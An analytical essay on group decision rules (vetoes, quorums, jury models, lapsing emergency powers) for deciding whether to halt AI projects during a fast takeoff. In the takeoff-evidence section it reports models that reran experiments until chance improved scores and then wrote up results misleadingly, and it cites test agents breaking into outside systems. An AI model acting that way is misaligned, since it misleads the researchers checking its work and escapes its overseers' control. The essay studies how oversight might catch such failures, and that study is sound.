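| Any one may block, and each follows their own signal | Almost never | 98.7% |
| Any one may block, and each allows for the decisive case | 17.7% | 42.6% |
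| One actor decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Careful reasoning removes more than half of the wrongful actions when anyone may act, and more than half of the wrongful inaction when anyone may block, but the remaining error rate is still far too high. If good and harmful interventions are equally common, a group of fifteen careful people who can each act alone makes the wrong choice 30% of the time. One of them picked at random would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

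Adding more careful people doesn't help. As the group grows, the chance of wrongful action when anyone may act tends to 42% and the chance of wrongful inaction to 19%. Under a veto rule, the two percentages are swapped. Caring more about one error mostly trades it for the other. If veto holders in a large group all think wrongly blocking is twice as bad as wrongly letting something through, wrongful inaction falls from 42% to 18%, but wrongful action rises from 19% to 54%.

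The trouble is that each actor has information the others need, and a choice between acting and staying silent conveys very little of it.

### Whether the randomising matters

The head of an AI company is unlikely to decide at random whether to halt a project, and *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) shows that nobody has to. People must randomise in the model only because it has just two possible signals. If evidence comes in degrees, each person can instead decide by whether the strength of their evidence passes a cutoff, as with the thresholds of 0.54 and 1.

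Duggan and Martinelli prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls to zero under every voting rule except unanimity, where it stays above zero. In one of their examples, the strength of the evidence follows an exponential distribution, and the error rates under unanimity don't depend on the size of the jury. If evidence of guilt is on average twice as strong when the defendant is guilty, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and both errors are equally bad, the jury convicts 25% of innocent defendants and acquits 50% of guilty ones.

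This result assumes a limit on how sure of innocence any one juror can be. Bostrom and colleagues' bell curve has no such limit, so a huge group could set its threshold so high that only an overwhelming estimate would pass, and the errors would slowly disappear. A limit seems much more realistic for a question like whether sabotage would stop a takeoff, which nobody has ever seen answered.

### Do people reason this way?

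When a jury must be unanimous to convict, each juror has a veto. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors suppose that everyone else has voted guilty, since their own vote matters only in that case, and some vote guilty despite their own doubts. Juries can then convict more innocent people under a rule meant to protect them. In the table, careful veto holders likewise let a harmful intervention through ten times as often as a majority does.

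*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested this on groups of three and six. Each volunteer privately drew a ball from a jar that held either mostly red or mostly blue balls, and the group then voted on which jar it was. The ball matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time. Some groups decided by majority, while others needed a unanimous vote to choose one particular jar, the equivalent of convicting. Some groups also held a straw poll first.

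Many volunteers did allow for their position. Under unanimity, those whose ball suggested innocence voted to convict a little over a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six. The theory predicted 31% and 65%, so the rate rose with group size, but by less than predicted.

The group results fit the theory less well. It predicted that unanimous juries would convict more innocent defendants than majority juries, but they convicted fewer. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both findings with a model in which people sometimes vote against their own best option. Such votes can reduce convictions under unanimity because a single vote to acquit frees the defendant.

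That matters for the veto problem, because a single mistaken vote can block a good intervention just as easily. Suppose six veto holders are each right 70% of the time. If they all follow their own signals, they block a good intervention 88% of the time. If those with doubts hold back their veto half the time, roughly as the volunteers did, that falls to 62%. Even with perfect reasoning, they would block it 49% of the time.

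Auction experiments are less encouraging. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reanalyses a 1994 study by Holt and Sherman, in which people bid for an item whose seller knew what it was worth. In one version the best bid was about 3, but the average was 3.78, because bidders overlooked that the seller would accept only if the item was worth less than the offer. In another version they bid 0.74 instead of about 1, because they overlooked that a higher bid would also win better items. Ignoring what winning implied about the item's value therefore led people to bid about a quarter too much in one version and about a quarter too little in the other.

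Practice seems to help people correct the error. Petersen cites a study of federal auctions in which firms made impressively rational bids. Those firms bid repeatedly and find out what they bought, whereas nobody will get to practise on a series of fast takeoffs.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves doubt that people can do the calculation, because human brains have limited computing power and the value of a real intervention is seldom a single number to compare with a threshold. They add that people may deceive themselves about how well they allow for their own fallibility. Someone convinced that they have already corrected for the unilateralist's curse is hard to argue with, whether or not they are right.

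A simpler remedy is for jurors to share their evidence before they vote. Duggan and Martinelli cite Peter Coughlan's finding that in the two-signal model a single straw poll lets jurors share everything they know, and they then have no reason to vote against their own evidence. But according to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the odd predictions about unanimity still hold when jurors simply vote one after another.

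### What the correction depends on

To adjust by the right amount, an actor has to know roughly how many others could also intervene. In the two-signal model, someone with a favourable signal should act 43% of the time if there are five actors, 15% if there are fifteen and 2% if there are a hundred. If fifteen people each believe there are only five, a harmful intervention goes ahead 82% of the time. If five people each believe there are fifteen, a good one fails 56% of the time.

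The leading AI companies are few and well known, so one of them could make a decent guess at how many others have considered the same intervention. An employee thinking of leaking a document or sabotaging a training run has much less information. Some colleagues may have considered it and decided against it, while others never thought of it, and their silence is no evidence that it is a bad idea.

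**Shared errors** do more damage. The figure of one in 1.6 million above holds only if the fourteen refusals are independent evidence. If all fourteen people relied on the same report, and the report is right 75% of the time, their refusals count as one piece of evidence. The actor's own favourable signal then balances the report, and the chance that the intervention is good is 50%. Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, argue that it is more realistic to model jurors as sharing evidence. Shared evidence also weakens majority voting.

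Agreement may also have nothing to do with the evidence. *When Consensus Acquits* considers panels of judges that sometimes follow a dominant member or an outside power that wants a conviction. When they do, they convict unanimously whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a unanimous conviction is no longer strong evidence of guilt.

Even a small chance that the others approved under pressure can undermine a lone blocker's reason to defer to them. Suppose fifteen people at an AI company must all approve a release, and one has doubts. If the other fourteen honestly followed independent signals, their agreement would make it almost certain that the doubter was wrong. But suppose there is a 10% chance that they would have approved anything because the chief executive wanted it. Pressure is then the likelier explanation for their agreement, because fourteen honest people would rarely all agree,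 even about a good release. Their approval now raises the chance that the release is good only from 50% to 54%. The doubter's own signal lowers it to 28%, so the doubter should block.

The last problem, and perhaps the worst for AI, is that people's values differ. Duggan and Martinelli assume in their model that all the jurors want the same thing, and they also leave out shared errors. If a rival company refuses to join a halt because it would lose money, its refusal is weak evidence about whether the halt is a good idea.

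People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about which error is worse. Suppose an actor in the group of three has a favourable signal and assumes that the other two declined. The actor should then put the chance that the intervention is good at 25%. Someone who weighs the two errors equally should hold back at that chance, but someone who thinks failing to act would be nine times worse than acting wrongly needs only 10% and should go ahead. A veto holder with an unfavourable signal who assumes that the other two agree should put the chance at 75%. That is enough for most people, but a veto holder who thinks wrongful action is nine times worse needs 90% and will block. Both have correctly allowed for their position, but the group's most extreme member still determines what it does.

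## How many people should have to agree

A group can stop its most extreme member from deciding by weighing the two errors once for the whole group and using the result to set a quorum. The quorum is the number of members who must agree before an intervention goes ahead. In a group of five, a quorum of one lets any member act alone, a quorum of three is a majority vote, and a quorum of five gives every member a veto.

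### One ratio for two errors

The right quorum depends on a single ratio, R, which the group estimates before anyone votes:

R = (cost of wrongful action × chance that the intervention is harmful) / (cost of wrongful inaction × chance that it is good)

Acting wrongly is as bad as wrongly failing to act if R is 1, and a hundred times as bad if R is 100.

The votes then add evidence. Someone who is right 80% of the time votes for good interventions four times as often as for harmful ones. Each vote in favour therefore multiplies the odds that the intervention is good by 4, and each vote against divides them by 4. With n independent members, each right with probability p, and k of them in favour, the group should act when:

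(p / (1 − p))^(2k − n) > R

For example, if four people vote to act and one votes against, the net three votes multiply the odds by 4³, or 64, so the group should act if R is below 64.

The result comes from economists who study committees. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) deals with people who share a goal but differ in how well they can judge the way to reach it, such as the three department heads who manage a firm. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) adds mistakes of unequal severity and unequal starting chances, and the inequality above is its theorem for equally skilled members. *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) generalises several of these results.

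For five members who are each right 80% of the time, the quorums and their error rates are:

| R | Votes needed | Harmful intervention goes ahead | Good intervention fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/1,024 | None | Always | Never |
| 1/1,024 to 1/64 | One | 67.2% | 0.03% |
| 1/64 to 1/4 | Two | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 1/4 to 4 | Three | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 to 64 | Four | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 64 to 1,024 | Five | 0.03% | 67.2% |
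| Above 1,024 | No vote is enough | Never | Always |

These figures assume that members vote for what they believe, which careful members may not do under unanimity.

### When both errors are permanent

Suppose an intervention is as likely to be good as harmful. Wrongly holding back causes a delay, which counts as a loss of 1, while wrongly acting can't be undone and counts as a loss of 100. R is then 100, and the right quorum is all five. The average loss per decision is 0.35 under unanimity, 0.47 if four votes are enough and 2.9 under majority rule. People who insist on full agreement before an irreversible step are right in this case, but they should also expect to miss most of the good interventions. The group does only somewhat better than if it never acted, when its average loss would be 0.5.

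Suppose a fast takeoff makes wrongful inaction as permanent and as bad as wrongful intervention, so that it also counts as 100. R falls to 1, and the right quorum falls to three. A group that still requires unanimity, and so gives every member a veto, loses 33.6 on average, nearly six times the 5.8 it would lose under majority rule.

That supports the veto objection, but it doesn't support acting alone. If one person supports the intervention and four oppose it, the chance that it is good is 1.5%, assuming the odds started even. Going ahead then makes sense only if wrongly holding back is more than 64 times as bad as wrongly acting. Pulling a fire alarm easily meets that condition, which is why anyone may do it, but attacking a data centre at the risk of starting a war does not.

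Even when the two errors are equally bad, R may not be 1, because it also depends on the chance that the intervention is good. If only one drastic proposal in ten is good, equally bad errors give an R of 9 and a quorum of four. If only one in a hundred is good, R is 99 and the quorum is five again. So someone can believe that a fast takeoff is coming, agree that inaction would be irreversible, and still reasonably demand unanimity because they think drastic steps seldom work. People who want a lower quorum have to show that such steps work often enough, as well as that inaction is dangerous.

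### A lead rather than a percentage

2k − n is the lead of the votes in favour over the votes against. If members are right 80% of the time, an R of 100 requires a lead of five. That means everyone in a group of five, ten votes to five in a group of fifteen, and only 53 to 48 in a group of 101. Requiring unanimity among fifteen such people would be the right rule only if R were above 67 million, and letting any one of them act would be the right rule only if R were below one in 67 million.

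The Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under ancient Jewish law, also decided cases by the margin of votes. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, a one-vote lead was enough to acquit, but a conviction needed a two-vote lead.

Poor evidence can favour acting as well as holding back. If the five members are right only 60% of the time, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, and a unanimous vote by only 7.6. At an R of 100, no vote could justify acting. But letting one member trigger action is now right once holding back wrongly is 3.4 times as bad as acting wrongly, and beyond 7.6 times the group should act even if all five members object. Nitzan and Paroush include a corollary that the decision-maker should ignore the advisers when the stakes and starting chances outweigh every possible vote.

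A quorum may therefore not settle arguments about takeoff, because the less its members know, the more the number who should have to agree depends on the value of R that somebody chose beforehand. If any one member could trigger an intervention, a group this unreliable would let 92% of harmful interventions through.

Members may also differ in skill. The best rule then weights each vote by the logarithm of that member's odds of being right. An expert who is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Four colleagues who are each right 60% of the time have combined odds of only about 5 to 1, so when R is 1 the expert should decide alone. The rule works only if the group knows who its experts are. Nobody has a track record with fast takeoffs, and a person about to act alone will usually believe they are the expert.

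A habit of caution is a better argument for a low quorum. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models committees whose members can be better at spotting bad proposals than good ones. This is true of the over-cautious group described earlier, whose shared caution was as large as the typical error. Each member approves half of the good interventions and 2.3% of the harmful ones. A vote in favour multiplies the odds that an intervention is good by about 22, while a vote against only halves them. One supporter against four opponents still leaves odds of about 1.5 to 1 that it is good, so with an R of 1 a single vote should be enough. If the caution is half as large, the right quorum is two. So people who say groups hold back too much could be right that quorums should be low, depending on how large the caution is.

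### Weitzman's rule for cooling the planet

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same weighing of errors to the problem of a single nation cooling the planet with aerosols. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) cites a rough estimate that enough reflective particles to offset this century's warming might cost about $8 billion a year, which a medium-sized economy could afford. The country that wanted the most cooling would set the level for everyone. Weitzman called this country the "free driver", by analogy with the free rider who lets others pay.

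In the model, every nation has a preferred amount of cooling. Each unit above that amount harms each of its citizens by λ, and each unit below harms them by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how harmful too much cooling is relative to too little. A small increase therefore harms everyone who already has enough by λ and helps everyone who wants more by 1 − λ. The total benefit exceeds the total harm only if the share of people who want more is larger than λ. So the best rule is to require a share of at least λ for any increase and at least 1 − λ for any decrease.

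Weitzman suggested, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, that too much cooling is three times as bad as too little. That makes λ equal to 3/4, so three-quarters of a world assembly would have to approve any increase, while one-quarter could force a decrease. A more cautious person might choose four-fifths and a less cautious one two-thirds. He also noted that in some scenarios too little cooling could be the worse mistake.

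Having a separate threshold for each direction also means that the result doesn't depend on the starting point, unlike with the Security Council's sanctions on Iraq. An assembly will end up voting for the same level of cooling whether it starts with too much or too little. An AI agreement built like this might let a quarter of its members force a slowdown and require three-quarters to lift it, and nobody would gain by being the first to establish the status quo.

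Weitzman called the proposal naive. It assumes that everybody has the same λ and that losses grow linearly. He also admitted he had no good answer to why countries would give up the right to decide for themselves. His main reason for hope was that cooling is so cheap that nobody has to argue about who pays. A halt to AI development lacks that advantage, since the leading companies and countries would give up the most.

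### Facts or values

The two rules look similar, but a vote means something different in each. In Nitzan and Paroush's model, all the voters want the same thing, and a vote is evidence about whether the intervention would achieve it. The voters in Weitzman's model want different things and none of them is mistaken, so each vote shows whether that voter would gain or lose from the intervention.

With 101 voters and a ratio of 3, 51 votes should be enough if the voters disagree about facts and each is right 80% of the time, because a lead of one is sufficient. If they disagree about values, and opponents would lose three times as much as supporters would gain, it takes 76 votes. In a larger group, the same narrow percentage lead is stronger evidence about the facts, but it still doesn't make up for the opponents' larger losses when the disagreement is about values.

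Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, reach a similar conclusion for unions of countries, where the best threshold for change depends on how strongly people favour the status quo compared with change. They also give a reason to doubt Weitzman's idea of weighting each country's vote by its population. In a union of three countries with one, one and three citizens, who each gain or lose the same amount, weighting by population lets the largest country decide everything, even when two of its citizens want something that the other three people in the union oppose. Giving each country one vote produces a higher average total benefit, 1.75 compared with 1.5.

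People seem able to choose roughly the right threshold. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers the possible gains and losses from a project and let them propose a voting rule before they learned which gain or loss would be theirs. The volunteers generally required more votes when the losers stood to lose more, but they didn't adjust the threshold enough. Fewer than half of the rules they chose were the best available, and together those rules would have captured 63% of the possible benefit.

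Disputes about AI mix both kinds of disagreement. Two laboratories may disagree about a question of fact, such as whether a system is dangerous, and also about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. A group that treats the whole dispute as factual will require too few people to agree whenever the losers have much more at stake than the winners. A group that treats honest doubts about the evidence as interests to protect will require too many.

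### Errors that members share

The formula's weakest step is counting each vote as separate evidence. Li and Hai let part of every member's judgment come from a common source, such as a report they have all read. If that source accounts for half the variation in their judgments, five members who are each right 80% of the time will unanimously approve a harmful intervention about 2.4% of the time, instead of 0.03% if they judged independently. Their unanimous approval then multiplies the odds by about 21 rather than 1,024. When R is 100, even a unanimous vote from this group can't justify acting. Since no quorum is stricter than unanimity, the group needs members who learn about the question in different ways.

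Majorities suffer too. With half the variation shared, even an infinitely large one is wrong 12% of the time.

Li and Hai tested the model on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which judged factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They estimated each language model's voting patterns on half the items and used the other half to compare quorums, treating one kind of error as up to four times as bad as the other. Choosing the quorum by how bad each error was, as if errors were independent, cut the average loss from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Allowing for shared errors cut it further, to 50.77, so most of the reduction came from weighing the two kinds of error. However, these questions had known answers, and there were hundreds of them from which to learn how reliable each judge was, whereas a group deciding whether to halt a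 takeoff would have neither a known answer nor that many past cases.

Asking the same model several times was nearly useless because its answers were almost perfectly correlated. Asking models from different families worked better, but they still shared more than half the variation in their errors.

Pressure on members can weaken a unanimous vote even more than shared evidence does. By the formula in *When Consensus Acquits*, a 0.3% chance that someone has forced all five members to approve cuts the strength of a unanimous vote as evidence from 1,024 to about 100. At around 0.5%, unanimity becomes weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote, because a dissenter at least shows that members were free to disagree. The Sanhedrin had a rule that fits this logic, which freed a defendant if every judge voted to convict. *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees* (2024) arrives at a similar rule for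 a different reason. If jurors are keener to convict than the lawmaker would like, the best rule convicts only when the number of guilty votes is neither too low nor too high.

### Who sets the ratio

Whoever chooses R also chooses the quorum. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, but a determined member persuades the others that holding back would be 100 times worse. The quorum drops from three to one, which lets that member act alone, and the chance that a harmful intervention goes ahead rises from 5.8% to 67.2%. A company that wants to keep building can do the opposite, exaggerating the harm of a halt until halting requires everyone's consent.

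Small exaggerations don't matter much. Starting from an R of 1, a member has to inflate the losses from inaction more than fourfold to lower the quorum at all, and more than 64-fold to be able to act alone. But arguments about extinction easily produce multipliers of that size, often because someone counts all future generations among the losses from inaction and forgets to count them among those from a disastrous action.

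Weitzman's remedy is to settle λ at a constitutional convention long before the threat arrives, when countries can't yet tell which side they will be on. In a fast takeoff, the true ratio may change quickly, and a quorum of five that was right last year may be badly wrong now. A group could agree in advance on two quorums and on what evidence would move it from one to the other. Waiting for more votes also has a downside, and *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) makes the lead that justifies acting depend on how many people have voted and how much time remains.

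The formula is useful only if the harm from each error is finite. Some people would say that both harms are infinite, since either error could end humanity, but then R is undefined, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. If only one harm is infinite, R is either infinite or zero, and the group should never act or always act, whatever its members have learned.

If both errors lead to the same catastrophe, its severity cancels out of the ratio, leaving only the probabilities. Suppose wrongly attacking a rival's project has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe, and wrongly leaving it alone has a 50% chance. If the attack is as likely to be good as harmful, R is 0.1 and two votes out of five are enough. If there is only a one in ten chance that the attack is good, R is 0.9 and the group needs three votes. If the chance is one in a hundred, R is 9.9 and the group needs four.

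## How to decide when there is little time to consult

A quorum helps only if the votes come in before it is too late to act. In a fast takeoff they may not, and a group that votes too slowly ends up doing nothing, whatever its members wanted. Acting without a vote avoids the delay but allows the errors that a vote would have prevented.

### How long a vote can take

Suppose the five people from the quorum table, each right 80% of the time, are deciding whether to halt an AI project. Wrongly halting and wrongly continuing would do equal harm, and the halt is as likely to be good as harmful. The group's average loss, as a share of the harm from one error, is 5.8% with a majority vote, 20% if it has appointed one member to decide, and 33.6% if any of the five may order the halt alone.

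If the chance to act closes during the vote, there is no halt. That is the wrong result half the time, so the loss is 50%. If c is the probability that the chance closes before the vote ends, then:

average loss from voting = 5.8% × (1 − c) + 50% × c

Voting therefore beats the appointed decider unless c is above about 32%, and beats letting anyone act unless c is above about 63%. If there is a 5% risk each day that the opportunity to intervene will close, c reaches 32% after about 7.5 days and 63% after about 19.

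The table gives the same limits for other speeds, assuming that the daily risk stays constant.

| Average time before the chance closes | A vote beats one appointed decider if it takes less than | A vote beats letting anyone act if it takes less than |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| One week | 2.7 days | 7 days |
| One month | 12 days | 30 days |
| Six months | 10 weeks | 6 months |
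| One year | 4.7 months | 12 months |

A vote is better than letting anyone act alone, even when voting takes almost as long as the chance to intervene lasts on average. An appointed decider is harder to beat, but even if the chance lasts only a day, a vote among five people is still better if they can hold it by conference call within nine hours. If they can't reach each other, the decider can imagine how the others would vote, which takes almost no time.

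Asking fewer people also saves time. If one person is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, so consulting two colleagues removes about half of the errors. Consulting two more removes far fewer. Suppose it takes a day to reach each colleague, and each day there is a 10% risk of losing the chance to intervene. The average loss is then 20% for someone who decides alone, 17.9% for someone who asks two colleagues and 21% for someone who asks four.

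People with poor judgment can wait longer for a vote. If each of the five is right only 60% of the time, a vote beats the appointed decider until c reaches 45%, which takes nearly 12 days at a 5% daily risk. If each is right 95% of the time, the limit is only two days. People with poor judgment lose less by waiting because their quick decisions are so often wrong.

This assumes that half of the proposed interventions are good. If only one in ten is good, a favourable judgment from one person who is right 80% of the time raises the chance that the intervention is good from 10% to only 31%. The appointed decider should then do nothing, which is also what happens if a vote runs out of time. A slow vote therefore can't do worse than the appointed decider, and if the quorum is raised to four, a vote that finishes cuts the average loss from 10% to 3.2%. Lack of time justifies letting one person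 act alone only if more than about one in five interventions of that kind are good.

### Days or months

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so estimates of its speed come from models and from measurements of how much AI already helps with AI research.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought published one of the few numerical estimates of how fast a takeoff could be. They guessed that an intelligence explosion driven by better software, with no increase in computing power, had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into the same period. Such a takeoff would last months, but at ten times the normal pace, AI would advance as much during a two-week vote as it now does in nearly five months.

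Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI warn that the whole debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. They want experiments, and some relevant measurements have appeared in the past few months.

The most alarming report is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz summarizes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

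Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies. Capabilities depend on both computing power and methods, so if AI sped up only the methods, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. In a simple model where both matter equally, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic staff informally put their own speedup at about twelve times.

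Cotra writes that if such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Even that timeline would leave months for a decision made today, though perhaps much less time for one made near its end.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other developers, which is plausible. But the redactions mean that the people who know most about how much time is left work for a company that others may want to halt.

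Tests of AI systems working without human help suggest a slower takeoff. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

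Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly. As long as people have to check every result, research can't go much faster than the checking. That suggests a takeoff would last months or longer, although Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports similar results on 45 research tasks that start from a working method and have a theoretical best score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap between the starting score and the theoretical best. A version of Astra released about a month earlier had closed 24.9%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the stage at which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The tasks allow at most 12 hours of computing on one chip, so they don't test whether an AI can run a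 long project.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the related criticism that most tests of automated research cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify.

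These findings are compatible with a doubling at Anthropic. AI can make researchers much faster while people still choose the questions and catch the mistakes. The speed of takeoff would then depend on how fast those people work, which leaves months for consultation. But the last human step might disappear suddenly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure just as they improve.

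Forecasts vary even more than the measurements. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, describes AI going from superhuman programming to superintelligence in about a year or less. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

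The whole takeoff lasts longer than a few days in all of these forecasts, but the time available for a particular intervention can be much shorter. A company may have hours to contain an AI that has escaped a test environment and months to decide whether to train its successor, so a single decision procedure is unlikely to suit both.

A group that doesn't know how fast things are moving should lean towards a fast vote. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the opportunity to intervene lasts a week on average and a 50% chance that it lasts a year. Voting then beats appointing one decider if the vote takes less than about seven days. If the vote takes longer, the risk of missing a short opportunity outweighs the benefit of the group's better judgment.

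Delay also starts before anyone votes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into outside systems. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. If an opportunity to intervene lasts six months on average, taking two months to notice the problem means missing the opportunity 28% of the time. Someone ready to act alone loses those two months too, so earlier detection would help under every decision rule, while skipping the vote might save only a week.

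### Emergency powers that lapse

People can avoid some of the trade-off by settling in advance who may act and for how long. In *The Emergency Constitution*, a 2004 article about terrorism, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting a government declare an emergency immediately, but only for the week or two the legislature needs to meet and debate. The emergency powers would then lapse unless a majority approved them for about two months. After that, each extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

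One official might be given the power to halt an AI project immediately while others gathered to vote. This would reduce wrongful inaction, because nobody would have to win a vote before the chance to intervene passed. It would also make wrongful halts more common, but most would end within two weeks.

Raising the required majority ends more harmful halts, but also more good ones. In the five-person model, going from 60% to 80% means requiring four votes instead of three. According to the quorum table, this cuts the share of harmful halts that survive from 5.8% to 0.7%, but the four-vote rule also ends 26% of the good ones. Ackerman wanted emergencies to become harder to prolong because he expected the danger to pass, and because a frightened government can keep special powers long after it has. But the danger from an unfinished AI project may not pass, and if the halt lapses for lack of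 a fourth vote, the project resumes.

The same device can protect against the opposite error if it applies to the project rather than the halt. Permission to continue a dangerous training run could lapse every two months unless a larger majority renewed it each time. The people who want to continue would then have to find the votes, which would make wrongful inaction less likely but wrongful halts more likely.

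Requiring a large majority restrains a government only if members judge for themselves. A frightening event can push everyone's judgment in the same direction, and then an 80% requirement may barely slow the government down. After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris in November 2015, the French National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency, which lasted almost two years.

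### Authority delegated before an attack

During the Cold War, a surprise attack could have killed the president or cut communications, leaving American forces with nobody who could order a response. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower therefore gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to get a decision from the president. The government kept these instructions secret for decades.

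This kind of delegation makes a response to a real attack more likely, but also a response to a false alarm. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this tension the "always/never dilemma" because leaders want their weapons to always work when they order their use and never go off without an order.

The balance between the two risks depends heavily on how often alarms are real. Suppose one crisis in twenty is a real attack, and that without delegation an attack would prevent any response 30% of the time. Delegating authority to ten commanders prevents that failure, but if each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly using the weapons in any false alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9%. Over twenty crises, delegation would on average prevent 0.3 failures to respond and cause about 0.9 wrongful uses.

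If two commanders had to agree, and their errors were independent, five such pairs would reduce the 4.9% to about 0.01%. Two people looking at the same warning screen are unlikely to make independent errors, but a second person can still help a great deal. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. By one crew member's account, the exhausted captain thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, until a senior officer on board, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him.

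Delegation is much safer when other people can undo the result. If an engineer with advance permission shuts down a training run because of a false alarm, the company loses some time and money and can restart from a saved copy. There is therefore a strong case for delegating the power to stop one's own project, even when most alarms are false. That case doesn't extend to attacking a rival's project.

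### A named person who can stop a system

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something close to this for AI companies. They ask each company to publish who can stop the training or release of a system, and whether anyone has used or tested that power. As a further step, they want an independent supervisor inside each company who could block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a certain size or letting agents operate outside a sandbox (a closed environment for testing software). The supervisor wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the company couldn't dismiss them. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions like these.

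For emergencies, they propose a short stop that only an outside body can extend. This reduces wrongful inaction because one person can stop a system immediately, but it also allows more wrongful stops. The authors acknowledge that a low threshold for stopping disrupts safe work, while a high one lets dangerous work continue.

A short stop has a big advantage over a permanent one because it keeps the choice open while others vote. Suppose any one of the five people in the earlier example may pause the project until all five have voted on a permanent halt. The pause would happen about 84% of the time, often needlessly, but the final decision would be wrong only 5.8% of the time. This is better than having one appointed decider as long as each pause does less than about 17% as much harm as a permanent mistake. Pausing doesn't help if the danger comes from a rival who keeps going.

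The power to stop something does nothing if nobody uses it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside him, and he died ten days later. Anyone there was allowed to press it, but nobody was responsible for doing so, an excuse that naming one responsible person removes.

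Rosenbacke and colleagues note that people who face too much personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend. If people are rarely blamed for failing to act, a nervous supervisor may let a dangerous run continue, but if the first catastrophe changes that, the next supervisor may stop everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the reasoning behind a decision instead of its outcome, and would also record and review decisions not to act. They cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

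One person's order may not be enough to stop a system made of many agents, and halting one part may leave the rest running. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible in principle, the technical means were mostly missing in cases involving agentic systems, while cases of economic or social harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to order it.

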